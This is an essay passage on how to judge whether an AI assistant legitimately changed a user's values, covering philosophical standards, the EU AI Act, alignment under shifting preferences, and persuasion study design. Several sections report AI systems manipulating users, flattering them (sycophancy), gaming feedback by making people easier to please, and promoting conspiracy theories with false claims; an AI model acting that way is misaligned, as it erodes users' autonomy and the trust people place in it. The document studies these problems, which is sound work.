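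Researchers on AI have not settled where to draw the line either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report calls this distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. It also warns that measures against manipulation will probably restrict some beneficial uses of AI, including in education.

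### Who directed the change

Ammann's standard focuses more on the person than on the influence. It is based on how much the person directed the process and how much they remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates it with three people who all come to love jazz.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert that a jazz-loving friend has taken him to. He suspects he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he appreciates the music as his friend does. He could have given up at any point. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort to acquire a value "aspiration". Elsa, by contrast, joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. She may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to control what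 happened to her.

In Ammann's example, Finley had no strong view of jazz until a recommender system began showing them videos about its joys. Within a few weeks, Finley was obsessed. Finley didn't set out to change, the system was designed more to make money for its owner than to serve Finley's interests, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. But Finley faced nothing like Elsa's cult. Ammann concludes that the case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

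All three end up with the same love of jazz, so the value itself can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling and Daniel's isn't. That is the best argument for a process standard of any kind. Finley's case also shows that a value change can meet one part of Ammann's standard without meeting the other, since Finley could have closed the app but hardly directed the process.

Readers raised several objections to Ammann's argument online. One pointed out that people take on new values whenever they join a new social group. They may start by pretending to share the group's values, then come to believe in them because that is easier than continuing to pretend. Nobody planned the change, and most of us think it is fine, which suggests that a change can be acceptable without much self-direction.

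The same reader offered a case in which self-direction isn't enough. In it, a pill makes a person 1% more like a mass murderer and comes with a million dollars. Someone might freely take one, but each pill makes the next more tempting, and after enough of them the person is someone they would once have dreaded becoming. They chose every step and could have stopped after any of them. Each pill seems to pass Ammann's standard, unless losing the willingness to stop also counts as a loss of control. Counting it gives a better answer, but the assessor must then tell which changes in willingness are losses of control and which are ordinary changes of mind.

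Another reader questioned whether a value change is acceptable only if the person can stop it partway, and compared it to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to halt halfway. The reader thought a change the person couldn't interrupt could be acceptable if they would approve of it now and would still approve of it if they knew more and had thought longer. Becoming a parent might be a real example, since it changes what people care about and they can't call it off halfway.

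Ammann finds this objection somewhat persuasive but has two worries about it. There may be no single better-informed self to consult, and even if there is, nobody knows what it would approve of. She accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she would rather lose those than give up the standard and risk something much worse. That caution seems reasonable for a system that affects millions of people, but it doesn't show that a particular uninterruptible change was wrong. A person who understands beforehand that they won't be able to stop has also directed the process to some extent.

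The ability to stop a conversation with an AI assistant is easy to overstate. Maya could close the window at any time, but she had no reason to if she hadn't noticed that talk of salary was changing her priorities. A person needs some awareness that their values are changing to be able to change course. On this point, Ammann's standard and the hidden-influence account lead to the same judgment, though Ammann's doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

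### Two people with the same values

Autonomy means, roughly, governing oneself by one's own values. According to historical accounts of autonomy, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how they came to have it.

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers. Ann works extraordinarily hard because of values she developed and examined for herself. Beth is just as talented but less driven. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. When Beth reflects on her new priorities, she wholeheartedly approves of them. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her values.

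If he is right, a test that looks only at a person's present state of mind can't measure autonomy. Ann and Beth are in the same state in the relevant respects, so they answer every questionnaire alike and make the same choices, even though Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. A record of Beth's values from before the brainwashing would show that they changed, but a similar record would show the same for a colleague who came to share Ann's values after a summer of hard thought. Only evidence about what happened in between could distinguish Beth from that colleague.

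Real influence is seldom this clear-cut, and it may leave signs. Someone whose values changed without much reflection may struggle to explain their new values, or may find good and bad arguments for them equally convincing. Either would be useful evidence, but someone who was manipulated may show neither, and someone who reasoned carefully may explain their reasoning badly.

On John Christman's 1991 account, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it. Their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and their lack of resistance can't be due to anything that inhibits reflection. To apply this to the evening of salary talk, an assessor could show Maya the transcript and point out how little of it concerned her father. The change would probably fail the test if she said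 she would have objected at the time, and would probably pass if she said the salary was what she had wanted to discuss.

Elsa's case shows why Christman needs the extra conditions. After a year in the cult, she might look back and approve of all its methods. Christman can answer that the cult damaged her ability to reflect, but then an assessor has to decide which influences damage reflection, and that question is close to the earlier one about manipulation.

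The account can also be too strict. A pianist who hates how her parents forced her to practise, and would have resisted if she could, might still regard her love of music as her own. Christman's later version handles this case better because its test is whether the person feels alienated from the value itself when she thinks about how it arose.

Mele's condition is limited in a different way, because most everyday influence would pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "global" manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's mind, from the ordinary kind, and reports that few philosophers have explored how the two relate. Maya can still reconsider the day after an evening's conversation, so Mele's condition gives an assessor little reason to object to the conversation.

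Some philosophers deny that history matters. Harry Frankfurt held that people who are wholeheartedly behind a desire are responsible for acting on it, however they came to have it. He could point out that nobody chooses their earliest values. A defender of Mele can reply that small children have not yet developed the capacity that Beth's brainwashers bypassed. That seems fair, but it is harder to apply to teenagers, who have some of that capacity and whose parents still shape them a great deal.

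### The standard in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some AI systems because of how they influence people. The prohibition has four main elements:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
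- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on subliminal techniques resembles the literal bypassing account, and the ban on deceptive ones resembles the trickery account. Gabriel and colleagues, discussing the European Parliament's similar draft of 2023, cite an analysis of many studies that found little effect from subliminal stimuli, so that part of the ban may apply to few real systems. The reference to informed decisions fits both trickery and hidden influence. The Act's introductory text also mentions techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, which brings in pressure and something like Ammann's requirement that people be able to stop. The article has no equivalent of Christman's question of whether people would reject the process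 once they knew about it.

The harm requirement doesn't come from any of these standards. Manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the target, an issue in the debate over well-meant nudges, but the Act doesn't prohibit harmless manipulation. The Act also concerns decisions. If an assistant used deception to change what someone cared about, but the person hadn't yet done anything harmful as a result and wasn't likely to, the article would probably not apply. A change that is lawful under the Act may therefore be illegitimate by every other standard here.

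### Maya's four histories

This table applies each standard to Maya's evening, assuming everything she read was true and the replies left out nothing important about the nurse. "Passes" means the standard gives no reason to object.

| Standard | She learned about the nurse | She remembered her sister | The talk dwelt on salary | She took the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Passes | Passes | Passes if the points were relevant reasons | Doubtful, because she got no reasons |
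| Hidden influence | Passes | Passes | Fails if someone intended a hidden tilt | Passes |
| Trickery | Passes | Passes if the two cases really are alike | Fails if the salary got more attention than it deserved | Passes if her trust was justified |
| Pressure | Passes | Passes | Passes unless the repetition wore her down | Passes |
| Self-determination (Ammann) | Passes | Mostly passes | Doubtful if she didn't notice the shift | Passes, because she asked and could have refused |
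| Would she reject the process? (Christman) | Passes | Passes | Depends on her reaction to the transcript | Probably passes |
| Capacity for critical control (Mele) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| EU AI Act | Not prohibited | Not prohibited | Probably not prohibited | Probably not prohibited |

The standards disagree most about how to rank the last two histories. Taking the advice looks worse if Maya needed reasons to weigh, because she only had an answer. (The entry says "doubtful" because the word of a reliable adviser is a kind of reason.) But the salary talk looks worse if she needed to see what was influencing her and decide whether to allow it, because when she took the advice she knew exactly what she was relying on. The second comparison is more relevant to an assessor concerned with value change, because the salary talk changed her priorities and taking the advice may not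 have.

The entry for Maya's sister is "mostly passes" because Maya didn't set out to re-examine her duty. The question was in a reply, and the memory came to her without her trying to recall it. If Ammann's standard required people to begin every change deliberately, very few discoveries would meet it. The standard gives more sensible answers if the ability to stop and think counts for more than who started the process. Maya compared the two cases herself and could have decided that they were different.

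Several conditions in the salary column are matters of fact. The developer's instructions and training objectives may show whether anyone intended the tilt, and the transcript shows how often the replies returned to the salary after Maya changed the subject. An interviewer can ask her whether she noticed. How much attention the salary deserved is not a matter of fact in the same way, and Maya's answer may depend on whether the interviewer asks before or after the conversation.

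## Judging a value change by whether the person endorses it

Since the values are Maya's, it seems natural to ask whether she approves of how they changed. But she may judge the change differently before and after it, and some philosophers would instead go by the opinion she would hold if she knew more and had thought for longer.

### The earlier self

If Maya's view that morning, before the change, decides the matter, nobody can earn her approval by changing her. That protection matters in cases like Alice's. She asked her assistant to help her eat well and ended up content with fast food. Because she has no complaints now, only her earlier self can object.

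The same rule would forbid a lot of moral growth. People who give up a prejudice usually held it sincerely, and might have been horrified to learn that they would lose it. We don't normally hold people to their earlier values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, notes that people are allowed to revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent, which makes sense only if we accept that their values can really change.

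Agnes Callard's work on aspiration suggests a way to relax the rule. Daniel, who fell asleep at the jazz concert, couldn't yet love the music for its own sake, so he had to begin with a reason he could already appreciate, such as wanting to hear what his friend heard. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". They have a "proximate face that speaks to the person she is now" (quoted by Lang) and another that she will fully see only once she has changed. An earlier self can therefore approve of pursuing a value without yet being able to judge it. This is enough to justify Daniel's change but does little to justify Maya's, because she wasn't trying to feel less bound by duty when she remembered her sister. Many discoveries about one's own values are just as unplanned.

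Lang asks what an AI adviser should do if its job is to help people live better by their own standards. He imagines one that models both the user as they are and the person they would like to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose a user who wants to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has cooked. The adviser mentions the aspiration, and the user answers that they no longer have it. The adviser's model may have been wrong from the start, the user's values may really have changed, or the user may be disowning a value they still hold because it is inconvenient tonight. The adviser will miss real changes if it sticks to the values the user started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor, and it will accept every excuse if it adopts whatever values the user now holds or aspires to, which he calls chasing the horizon.

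Lang rejects both as general policies. His adviser would by default support the outlook that the user endorses on reflection, but that outlook would stay open to challenge, because an impulse a person can't justify can be better than a principle they endorse. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. Users have to defend the claim that their values have changed, but not the new values themselves. The burden of proof is heavier when the change is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated. If the evidence stays unclear, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits.

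Maya could meet that burden by describing the memory of her sister, but she would struggle to do so after an evening of talking about salaries. Both results seem right. Still, the method favours articulate people over those who changed for good reasons they can't put into words. It also treats the ability to give reasons for a value as a sign of really holding it, but experiments suggest that people can argue fluently for positions they never took.

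### The later self

By evening, Maya has heard everything she had heard that morning, and more. If learning improves judgement, her evening opinion should carry more weight. But successful manipulation also makes people approve of changes they would have condemned beforehand. Elsa approves of the cult that taught her to venerate jazz, and Beth approves of the values that the dean's brainwashers gave her.

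A system can change people's preferences without anyone planning it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses Sharadin's argument that a system that predicts preferences can become more accurate either by predicting better or by changing people to fit its predictions. In Villiger's example, Netflix keeps recommending a type of film that a viewer only moderately enjoys, and the viewer keeps watching because they don't want to search forever. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the viewer may come to love these films. Villiger is describing a possibility, not a measured effect of Netflix. If it happened, the viewer's satisfaction would be sincere, so asking about it wouldn't reveal that the recommendations had changed their taste.

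The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why the difficulty remains even without manipulation. She imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends have all done it and say they love it. Before the change, this person can't know what a vampire's life is like, and so can't say how much they would value it. Afterwards they know, but they judge it by preferences that the change gave them. Neither the earlier nor the later self is therefore a neutral judge. Paul's real-life example is becoming a parent.

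Villiger argues that even an ideal AI system couldn't close this gap, because the data it would need don't exist. An assistant could tell Maya that most people who moved away from an ageing parent were glad they did, but moving may have changed what those people cared about.

But Paul's argument applies better to the move than to the conversation. Living in another city for five years might make Maya someone her present self can't imagine. One evening of talk probably won't, and she can still remember that evening why staying seemed right in the morning. An assessor who asks her soon afterwards whether she endorses the change is therefore in a better position than one who asks the vampire in Paul's example.

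### An idealised self

Railton proposed in the 1980s that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of them would want their actual self to want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) applies a similar idea to humanity, proposing that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

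Under this standard, the verdict can match either Maya's earlier view or her current one. The change is acceptable if she would still feel less bound to stay after learning everything relevant and thinking it through, even if it would have shocked her that morning. If she would give up the new priority on reflection, the change isn't acceptable, no matter how pleased she is with it now.

But idealising Maya may have more than one outcome, as Ammann feared. Suppose she hears from a woman whose father died after she moved away, and from a man who stayed and came to resent his father for it. The story she hears first may affect how she takes the second. More information doesn't remove this effect, and "fully informed" doesn't specify an order. Some kinds of knowledge also exclude each other. David Sobel gives the example of an Amish life. Part of its character is not knowing the alternatives,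 so someone who has tried them all can no longer know what living it is like.

A modest reply is to judge a change only when every reasonable way of idealising Maya leads to the same verdict. That probably covers the nurse, because the visits give Maya more of what she already wanted. But the verdicts might well differ on how much her career should matter, and then the standard gives no answer.

The other objection is that nobody can ask an idealised self for its opinion, so someone has to predict it, and the assistant is an obvious candidate. Lang's adviser is designed to give users the advice it predicts they would give themselves if they were more like the people they wish to be. People often give machines more authority than they deserve, and a user who accepts a false description of their own aspirations may come to fit it. Lang calls this danger the "Interference Problem". The prediction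 then comes true, so checking it against the user's later values wouldn't expose the mistake. Lang would reduce the risk by letting users choose how strongly the adviser influences them and by making caution the default, which helps most with users who are already alert to the problem.

Human assessors have their own biases. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a replication of a study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe, found that people are more likely to think a change reveals someone's true self when the change is morally good than when it is bad or neutral. An assessor who says that Maya, deep down, wants to stay with her father may be reporting their own view of what good daughters do.

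### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues formulate the question of whose approval counts mathematically. Researchers usually model an AI system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step *t* the world is in some state *s*ₜ, the system takes an action *a*ₜ, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function *R* scores the step. The system's task is to maximize the expected total score.

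In their version, the person also has a cognitive state, *θ*, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the world. The total over *T* steps becomes

Σ *R*(*θ*; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed from *t* = 0 to *T* − 1,

and the designer has to decide which *θ* does the scoring. If one course of action is best according to every *θ* the person could reach, the decision doesn't matter. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", as it is with Bob, who wants no conspiracy theories until the system converts him and wants them constantly afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

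| Notion of alignment | Whose ratings count | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as they are then | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in starting values or make later selves miserable |
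| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves the person would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave their natural shift unchanged | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's for the next step only | It can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
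| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose that self, and serving it can change the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Often only inaction qualifies |

The weakness of relying on the later self's judgment is clearest here. Under real-time reward, converting Bob was worthwhile only from the third step. Under final reward it is worthwhile immediately, because the converted Bob also rates the exposure that converted him, and he gives it +100. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after reading it. A reply that wins them over with flattery can score as well as one that deserves a high score.

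A system that serves only a person's starting values, as in the initial-reward row, can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and he isn't pursuing it. An assistant that serves his ambition will push him into poetry. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, wishes the assistant hadn't changed him, and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

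Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This rules out both Derek's career in poetry and converting Bob. It would also rule out most help that anyone might later regret, and in many cases the only policy left is to do nothing.

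Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change. Their evidence is a set of small invented examples, which prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real users. The problem arises in these examples even though they assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

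Because the model's *θ* includes beliefs as well as preferences, telling Maya about the nurse counts as influence, just as wearing down her sense of duty does. Taken literally, ParetoUD would even give a veto to a Maya who wrongly thought the nurse was a fraud. An assessor therefore has to apply the tests that separate beliefs from values before using the model.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* later reported training experiments that gave evidence of manipulation by trained systems, which the model's invented examples couldn't provide. Carroll and colleagues admit that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about how one's own preferences should change, and Lang addresses this limitation. In his proposal, a person's picture of who they want to be includes how they want to get there, such as losing weight by diet and not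 by any means necessary. That information would help with Alice and Bob, but it doesn't settle which self should supply it.

### What people's approval is worth

Any usable endorsement standard relies at some point on what people say they approve of. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested how firmly people hold the moral opinions they state. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

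The questionnaire used a magician's trick in which some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and came off, exposing reversed versions of those statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should be *forbidden* to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be *permitted* to. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two that had been reversed.

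Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the recorded explanations. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their own stated view. Even when participants had given an extreme answer of 1 or 9, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing them.

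So a fluent defence of a value is poor evidence that the person held it before or reached it by reasoning. The experiment also suggests that a person's earlier opinions are an unreliable standard for judging later ones, since people may argue against an opinion minutes after giving it. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that such attitudes aren't real, and suggest they may reveal a useful openness to change. They didn't test how long the reversed views lasted, because they explained the trick to everyone at the end.

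Memory doesn't protect people much either. In an experiment with a later memory test, *Self-delivered misinformation* found that when participants had missed a reversal, 68% of their remembered answers had moved in its direction. They misremembered only 19% of unaltered answers. If Maya says she never felt strongly about staying, she may sincerely believe it and still be mistaken.

Secretly altering people's survey answers changed how people intended to vote in a Swedish experiment but not in an Argentine one. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered answers before a Swedish general election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that participants in Argentina felt less confident about altered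 answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. It may therefore be worth asking Maya how sure she is as well as what she thinks.

A person's approval of the assistant is no more reliable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. In one of their three experiments with people, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

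On seven-point scales, participants who used the agreeing version of the chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair".

These figures compare an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one. There was no neutral chatbot, and the procedure includes no rating from before the chat, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves. Nobody knows who was at fault in the conflicts, either. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. The gaps in how right participants felt were larger in those experiments,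 at 2.04 and 1.53 points.

A standard that asks only whether the person endorses the change before and after the conversation can miss sycophancy. Someone who starts out thinking they behaved well in a quarrel, and ends up even surer, would have no objection at the start and would be delighted at the end. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined have the same weakness. The version of the person most likely to object is one who has heard the other side of the quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues found that replies agreeing with the user were less likely to mention that side.

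### What a usable test needs

An assessor can't consult an ideal Maya, but can improve the conditions under which the actual one answers. The evidence suggests four conditions.

Maya needs full disclosure of how the change came about, not just a label saying that the replies came from an AI. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it swayed their judgements just as much. Maya should see the transcript, the assistant's instructions and what its replies left out. She should also see a record of what she thought beforehand, because her memory of it may have shifted.

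Some delay is also necessary, so that a passing emphasis can fade, as it did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. But delay alone does not rule out manipulation, because the effect of persuasion can last, as it did in the study by Teng and colleagues.

During that time she should hear the best case for her earlier view, preferably from someone who holds it and not from the same assistant. That case can be manipulative too, so it has to meet the same standards as her conversation with the assistant.

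Finally, the person needs a real chance to reverse the change, because people who can't go back have a strong motive to approve of where they are. She needs to be able to reverse the value as well as the decision, since someone who has lost all sense of why the old view mattered can no longer choose between it and the new one.

The assessor should ask separately about the new value and how she came by it, since the pianist who hated her parents' methods may still love music. If Maya rejects the change under these conditions, that is good evidence against it, but her approval would be weaker evidence in its favor because Beth would probably approve too. The test works best when the influence has left the person's ability to reflect intact, which is usually the case after a single conversation.

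Suppose an interviewer recorded Maya's priorities on the morning of the conversation and returns a week later, before she has answered the firm. If she only learned about the nurse, the interviewer has little to test beyond whether the visits are real, because she would have welcomed the news that morning. If she took the assistant's advice, she has to endorse her reliance on it. She might no longer do so if she learned, for example, that the assistant tells nearly everyone in her position to take the job.

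After the salary talk, she could read the transcript and spend an afternoon with her father before answering. If she then goes back to giving her career the weight she gave it that morning, she doesn't endorse the change. She might instead say that she had always been ashamed of wanting the job and that the conversation let her admit it. If she still thinks so after hearing the case for staying, she has given the change her informed approval, even though the way it came about looked doubtful.

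The memory of her sister needs the test more than it first appears to. An aunt who thinks Maya should stay might point out that when Maya's sister moved abroad, their father was well and had Maya nearby, but if Maya leaves, he will have nobody. That could be the difference between the two cases that Maya failed to find. If it restores some of her sense of duty, part of what looked like better reasoning was an oversight. If she considers it and still feels free to go, her approval means much more than it did that evening.

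All of this is easier before she moves. Once she has given up her home and started the job, she has reasons to be pleased with her choice whatever she would otherwise think of it. A three-month trial with her old job held open would keep returning a real option for longer, but the longer she lives in the new city, the more her life there will shape the values she uses to judge it.

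## Choosing the baseline and the comparison group

Comparing Maya's priorities that morning with her priorities that evening shows how far they moved, but not why. Her sister might have phoned in the afternoon, or Maya might have changed her mind by thinking about the offer all day. To learn what the assistant contributed, a researcher needs to know how she would have changed without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers observe other people in her place. What they can conclude depends on who those people are and what they did instead of talking to the assistant.

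### An invented study with four groups

Suppose a researcher recruits several hundred people facing a decision like Maya's and randomly assigns each to one of four groups. Before and after, everyone fills in a questionnaire that scores how much more weight they give their career than their family. Every group's average score starts at 0.

The first group gets no help. The second reads a fixed text that sets out the relevant facts and considerations. The third and fourth discuss the same facts and considerations with an assistant, whose replies emphasize career for the third group and family for the fourth.

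| Group | Average change |
|---|---|
| No help | +0.1 |
| Fixed text | +0.3 |
| Conversation | +0.7 |
| Conversation stressing the opposite considerations | −0.2 |

The third group's total change from before to after was 0.7. The group without help changed by 0.1, perhaps because people kept thinking about their decision. This estimates the natural shift, the change that would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the total leaves 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 as the effect of using the assistant.

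Some of that 0.6 may come from facts that people could have learned anywhere. Readers of the fixed text, the information-matched control, got the same facts and considerations without the conversation. They moved by 0.3, so the conversation added 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 beyond the facts, and the facts account for the other 0.2.

A clinic deciding whether to offer its patients an assistant or nothing would want the 0.6. An assessor who suspects the assistant does more than inform people would want the 0.4 and the difference between the two conversations, 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9.

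### The formula and its assumptions

These subtractions are examples of difference-in-differences, which Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, describe as one of the most popular ways to estimate causes outside experiments:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

Each term is a group average. To see what the formula assumes, write *Y*₁ for a person's score before and *Y*₂ for their score after. Each person has two possible later scores, *Y*₂(1) with the assistant and *Y*₂(0) without it. The researcher wants the average of *Y*₂(1) − *Y*₂(0) among users, but never sees *Y*₂(0) for a user. The formula fills the gap with the users' starting average plus the comparison group's change. This works if

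E[*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0) | users] = E[*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0) | comparison group],

where E means the average. The left side is the users' natural shift and the right side is the comparison group's. Researchers call this assumption "parallel trends". It allows the groups to start at different levels, provided that they would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

Random assignment makes this true, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Suppose instead that people had chosen whether to use the assistant, and those who chose it were already turning towards their careers and would have moved by 0.4 without it. The researcher would still subtract 0.1 and report an effect of 0.6, when the real effect was 0.3.

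The formula also assumes that the assistant has no effect before people use it. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* that this sounds trivial because causes come before their effects. Researchers usually worry that people will change their behaviour once they know what is planned. If Maya knew at breakfast that she would discuss the offer with an assistant that night, she might have started weighing it before the interviewer arrived. If such early weighing had already moved her group's average from 0 to 0.2, the group's measured change would be 0.5 and the estimated effect 0.4 instead of 0.6.

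Finally, one person's use of the assistant must not change another person's score, which is hard to guarantee when people talk to each other.

### Matching the information

A fixed text doesn't control for information if the conversation contains more facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK either talked to an AI system that argued for a political position or read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than its message did, and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) more than its message did.

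In the same study, persuasive strategies worked better the more factual claims they produced, by about 0.30 points per claim. If that relationship is causal, about ten extra claims would explain the whole advantage of a conversation with GPT-4o over a 200-word message it wrote. When prompted to use information, one version of the model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, which would be hard to fit into 200 words. So the comparison doesn't show whether interacting with the model had any effect beyond supplying more claims.

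A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026), found a similar pattern when it compared AI systems with human experts. The AI systems were more persuasive, but after coaching, the experts could tie with an AI system limited to human reply speed and message length. Much of the apparent power of conversation may therefore come from the amount of information provided.

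The choice of comparison can reverse a practical conclusion. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 1,297 parents whose children had not, or might not have, been vaccinated against HPV. Parents were assigned to no message, official health materials, a chatbot that wrote in its usual style or one that kept its replies short. Compared with no message, the chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 and 0.33 standard deviations, but the materials raised it by 0.53. After 45 days, only the materials still had an effect, and it was modest. Without the materials as a comparison, the chatbots would have looked like a useful addition.

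Even these materials didn't match the chatbots exactly. They were 589 to 680 words long, while the two chatbots averaged 821 and 373 words and were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Dropout was also uneven. About 62 of the 324 parents in each chatbot group gave no answer straight afterwards, compared with 34 of the 324 who got no message. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the parents who stay may not be. If parents who disliked the chatbot's arguments were more likely to leave, the rest would look more persuaded. Sehgal and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis by estimating the missing answers, and other methods gave similar results.

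It is still unclear how much a conversation adds to the effect of a text. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight one-shot conditions and four interactive ones, but with so few conditions it could easily have missed a real difference.

A closer match would pair each person who talks to the assistant with someone who only reads. The researcher plainly lists the facts and considerations from the conversation and gives the list to the reader for as long as the conversation lasted. The times should match because a longer task gives people more time to think. The conversations that Rahman and colleagues compared with a fixed text took about four minutes longer. The match still isn't perfect, because the first person's questions determined which facts came up, and those facts may matter less to the reader.

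### When the result depends on emphasis

In the invented study, the 0.9 gap between the two conversations deserves more attention than the 0.4 effect, which might mean that discussion helped people understand the facts better. Both conversations covered the same considerations, so people responding only to the strength of those considerations should have reached about the same balance whichever side the assistant emphasized. Since they ended 0.9 apart, something other than the content affected at least one group.

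The gap doesn't show which group that was. The family-side conversation might have corrected a bias people already had, while the career-side conversation exploited it. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out a problem with the assistant either, because both versions might have flattered people in the same way.

It also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Reasonable people differ over how much a career should count against a parent's care, and there may be no single correct weighting. Two people who each spend an evening on a different one of these considerations may come to understand it more fully and settle at different ends of the reasonable range. Emphasis can also carry information. If Maya has found that the assistant usually dwells on what matters most in a decision, she can reasonably treat a long discussion of salary as evidence that salary matters. Whether her view is sound would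 then depend on whether the emphasis deserved that trust.

The argument requires the two conversations to contain the same facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show why. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI system that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, belief on a 100-point scale rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a gap of 25.7. But more than a quarter of the checkable claims made for the theories were plainly false, so the two groups were given different evidence.

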